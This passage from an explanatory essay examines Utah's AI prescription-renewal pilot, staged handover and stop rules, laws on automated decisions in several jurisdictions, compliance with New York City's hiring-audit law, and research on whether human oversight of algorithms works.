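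The state doesn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit because it left most outcome measures for later phases. That order is reasonable for safety, but phase one can't establish the software's value. The pilot can't measure how much time the software would save while a doctor approves every renewal.

In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), the state promised to track safety, cost, and whether patients get refills on time and keep taking their medicine. It needs a comparison group for this, but people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from people who don't, as the state recognises. It could offer the service to a random half of applicants and compare how many in each half still have their medicine three months later.

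### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, since the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The board recommended suspending the program immediately.

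The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They also pointed out that the board is advisory and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

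Doctors' approval was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients get the pills before a doctor checks the refill. The board describes what should happen at every refill, while the office describes what often happens. Having doctors from elsewhere check a sample of ordinary refills in Utah clinics would show how much actual practice differs from the board's description.

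Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also objected to treating renewals as routine, arguing that they often require individual judgement about overdue tests or new side effects. The American College of Physicians opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep," in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original got.

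The pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then the state had begun an independent review and formed a working group with the board. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In October 2026 the state approved three more health pilots and signed agreements with two large hospital systems. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help with oversight. One of the new pilots is a second refill service, from August AI. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), its software also screens for suicide risk, and licensed prescribers will again start by reviewing refills in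 advance. Doctronic's results don't show how well August AI's software works, so the state has to collect new results for it.

Doctronic's 12-month agreement, signed in October 2025, allows one extension of up to a year. The health care AI newsletter Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running in December 2026 (*Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026), so the state has presumably extended it.

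### What a staged handover needs

Each stage needs entry criteria written before anyone sees the results. Utah has useful checks before a pilot starts. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside reviewers read the proposal, and the company supplies a working version for the office to test and try to break. But the agreement with Doctronic bases the move from one phase to the next on the number of patients, and officials added only that the company must first demonstrate "consistent safety." A better criterion would be a maximum number of serious errors in each class of drug, as judged by doctors who don't work for the company and haven't seen the software's answer.

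A named person should answer for the decisions. Utah agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals by Doctronic's software, as long as the doctor doesn't deal with the patient directly. The named doctor may therefore answer for very little. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, according to Becker's.

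Monitoring is useful only if somebody has decided what result would stop the system. Suppose the service handles 1,000 renewals a month in phase three, doctors check a random 100 of them, and the software normally makes a serious error in 1% of cases. A rule to stop after one error would halt the service in 63% of normal months, and officials would soon learn to ignore it. A rule to stop after three errors would halt it in about 8% of normal months, or about once a year. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the three-error rule would stop the service within a month 88% of the time.

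The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, a broader power than any numerical rule would give. But the officials who would use that power also announced the pilot. In Robodebt, the people who could have stopped the scheme would have opened a gap in their own budget by doing so. A number written down in advance makes bad results harder to explain away, and it protects the company from an official who stops the pilot after one alarming news story.

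Finally, a person has to be able to take the decision back from the computer. If Utah stopped the service tomorrow, its users would need a doctor to renew their prescriptions, and many may have come to the service because they didn't have one. An executive at Intermountain Health, one of the two hospital systems, told reporters that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035. He offered this as a reason to use AI, and it is one, but it also means that a service the state could easily switch off in 2026 might be almost impossible to switch off ten years later.

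The benefits office could write its own stages like this. By its earlier figures, about 3.3% of the agent's approvals go to people who don't qualify.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move on | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Nothing that affects a claimant | Senior caseworkers have checked 1,000 claims, and the agent's weighted mistakes are below the caseworkers' | Doesn't apply |
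| Approval | Propose payments, which a caseworker approves | Three months with every proposal saved before review, and an error rate no higher than in the trial | The error rate is clearly higher than in the trial |
| One district | Pay covered claims alone | Six months without a pause | 13 or more wrong payments in a monthly sample of 200 |
| Everywhere | Pay nine tenths of covered claims alone | Doesn't apply | The same rule, applied in each district |

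An agent that is working normally would reach 13 wrong payments in about one month in 50. If its error rate doubled, it would reach 13 in just over half of months, so the office might not notice until the second month or later. The office could find out sooner by checking more claims. At every stage, the head of claims decides whether to move on, but a pause takes effect without her approval. The caseworkers who keep a tenth of the claims would be the first to take over the rest.

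### Which laws force which question

An office can skip these checks unless someone can hold it accountable. Several governments have written rules on automated decisions, and they differ in whom they bind and in which of Moor's questions they require answers to.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Competence question | Value question | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Test before launch, monitor afterwards | State the reasons for automating, and leave the most serious decisions to people | In force, revised in 2025 |
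| US federal rules on high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Test before launch, monitor afterwards | Identify the expected benefit and weigh it against the risks | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | Any organisation that decides about people from their data | Hardly at all | A person can refuse a fully automated decision, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
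| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use the systems | Accuracy, risk management, records and human oversight | Some users must assess the effects on people's rights | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's ban on AI-only firing | Employers | Hardly at all | Keep people in the decision to fire someone | Passed in September 2026 |
| Utah's draft law on clinical AI | Hospitals, developers and clinicians | Name the version and the patients it is used on | Keep software that acts alone inside supervised pilots | Draft for the 2027 session |

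Canada's directive comes closest to making a department ask both questions before it delegates a decision. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which sorts the system into one of four levels by how serious and reversible its effects are. The computer may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The department also has to publish the assessment and tell people how to challenge a decision. The directive doesn't cover provinces or private companies, so many of the decisions that matter most to Canadians fall outside it.

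The US rules, set out in a White House memorandum of April 2025, cover federal agencies' use of AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who oversee it and offer people a way to appeal. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. These rules would not have applied to MiDAS, because Michigan's unemployment agency is a state agency.

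Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives each person a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can still automate such a decision where a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. It then usually has to let the person speak to a human being and contest the result. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee sign off every automated result. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when an employee formally refuses the loan. But an organisation can comply fully with Article 22 without ever finding out whether its system is accurate.

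The AI Act would fill much of that gap for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Suppliers will have to state how accurate a system is and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. Organisations that use it will have to assign overseers with the necessary training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for these systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 remains the EU's main general rule on automated decisions about people.

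California's ban on firing by AI alone means a person must decide to fire a worker, but it doesn't specify how much that person must know or do. Article 22 has the same weakness.

Utah's draft law, which the state posted in November 2026, is more specific about this than the others. A licensed clinician has to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft excludes five practices:

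- spot checks that leave some outputs unread
- reviews done only once the patient has the result
- making sure that the software worked or that every box is filled in, without judging the output itself
- default approval, where an output takes effect if the clinician does nothing
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or missing facts needed to judge the case

The doctors at Cigna who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal would fail the last test. Phases two and three of Doctronic's pilot would fail the first two, so under the draft the service could continue only under a supervised agreement with the state, as it does now. Such an agreement could not waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider can. For every AI tool, a hospital would have to record the version, the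 patients it is used on, who may act on its output, who is told when it fails and who is legally responsible.

Neither the draft nor a separate executive order signed by Utah's governor would make the hospital prove that the tool works better than its clinicians. The order, described in KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*, concerns human review of automated decisions that affect people's rights, and openness about AI's part in them. Both make it clearer who decides, but leave most of the competence question to the organisation that wants to use the system.

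The Utah Legislature requires the AI office to report the program's findings and outcomes to one of its committees every year before 30 November, along with any legislation the office recommends.

### Whether anyone complies

New York City's rules on automated hiring tools show how little a law can achieve when the companies it regulates decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion have had to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement.

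In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that they had checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers didn't use such tools, and others may have concluded that their managers relied on the tools too little for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance."

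The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review of the city department in charge. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, as one would expect when candidates don't know that software has rejected them.

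Full compliance wouldn't have answered the competence question either. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. For each group, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group and pass, even though its choices would have nothing to do with who could do the job. Auditors can use these scores to find a serious form of unfairness. An employer still needs separate evidence that the tool chooses good workers, and the law doesn't require any.

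### The case against relying on human oversight

Most of these laws depend on a person to check the computer. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that this is a mistake. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People generally can't do the checking the policies require, since they follow bad advice, reject good advice and rarely improve the results. The policies also give governments a reason to adopt faulty systems, because an official can always point to the person checking the system. When something goes wrong, that person may get the blame instead of the agency that bought it.

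Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all for a given decision. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that the oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. In Moor's terms, the agency would answer the value question first, and would test the human overseer's competence as well as the computer's.

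The evidence on overrides largely supports him. Most of the 62 judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm they were overriding, though a few beat it. But MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff took part. The two sets of cases may have differed, but it is hard to conclude that Michigan's claimants would have been better off without staff.

Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. A reviewer can hear a claimant's reasons, grant an exception or stop the system after a strange run of decisions, and an experiment that counts correct predictions measures none of these. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. These conditions are reasonable, though an office would have to provide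 most of them. The Cigna doctors had no time to learn anything about the patient, and the naviHealth staff had targets that discouraged them from intervening.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts Green's point that human overseers can't simply be trusted, and suggests designing institutions that distrust them. Overseers would have to justify their decisions and serve for limited periods, and others would check their work. This has the same problem as Green's proposal, since every additional checker is also a person in an institution with its own interests. Public review has this problem too. Robodebt went through Cabinet and into the budget, and the officials who misled their colleagues would presumably have misled a public hearing as well. A hearing would have been more likely to catch the problem if the department had first had to publish the results of a test on a few hundred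 old cases.

The law can also change how a reviewer behaves. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A doctor who knows this has a reason to go along with the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. The share siding with the patient fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so publishing a system's error rate may make it safer to disagree with it.

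In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag. Reading the scan first therefore offers some legal protection. It also gives the hospital the independent judgement it would need to find out whether its reviewers add anything to the AI's reading.

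Utah's draft would protect a clinician who follows a wrong output, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. That is fair to a doctor who had no sign of a problem. But if clinicians are safer in court when they agree with the software, a high rate of agreement is weaker evidence that the software is right. A hospital can test whether its clinicians catch errors by planting a few wrong recommendations in the queue, with someone assigned to correct them before they reach a patient, and counting how many the clinicians reject.
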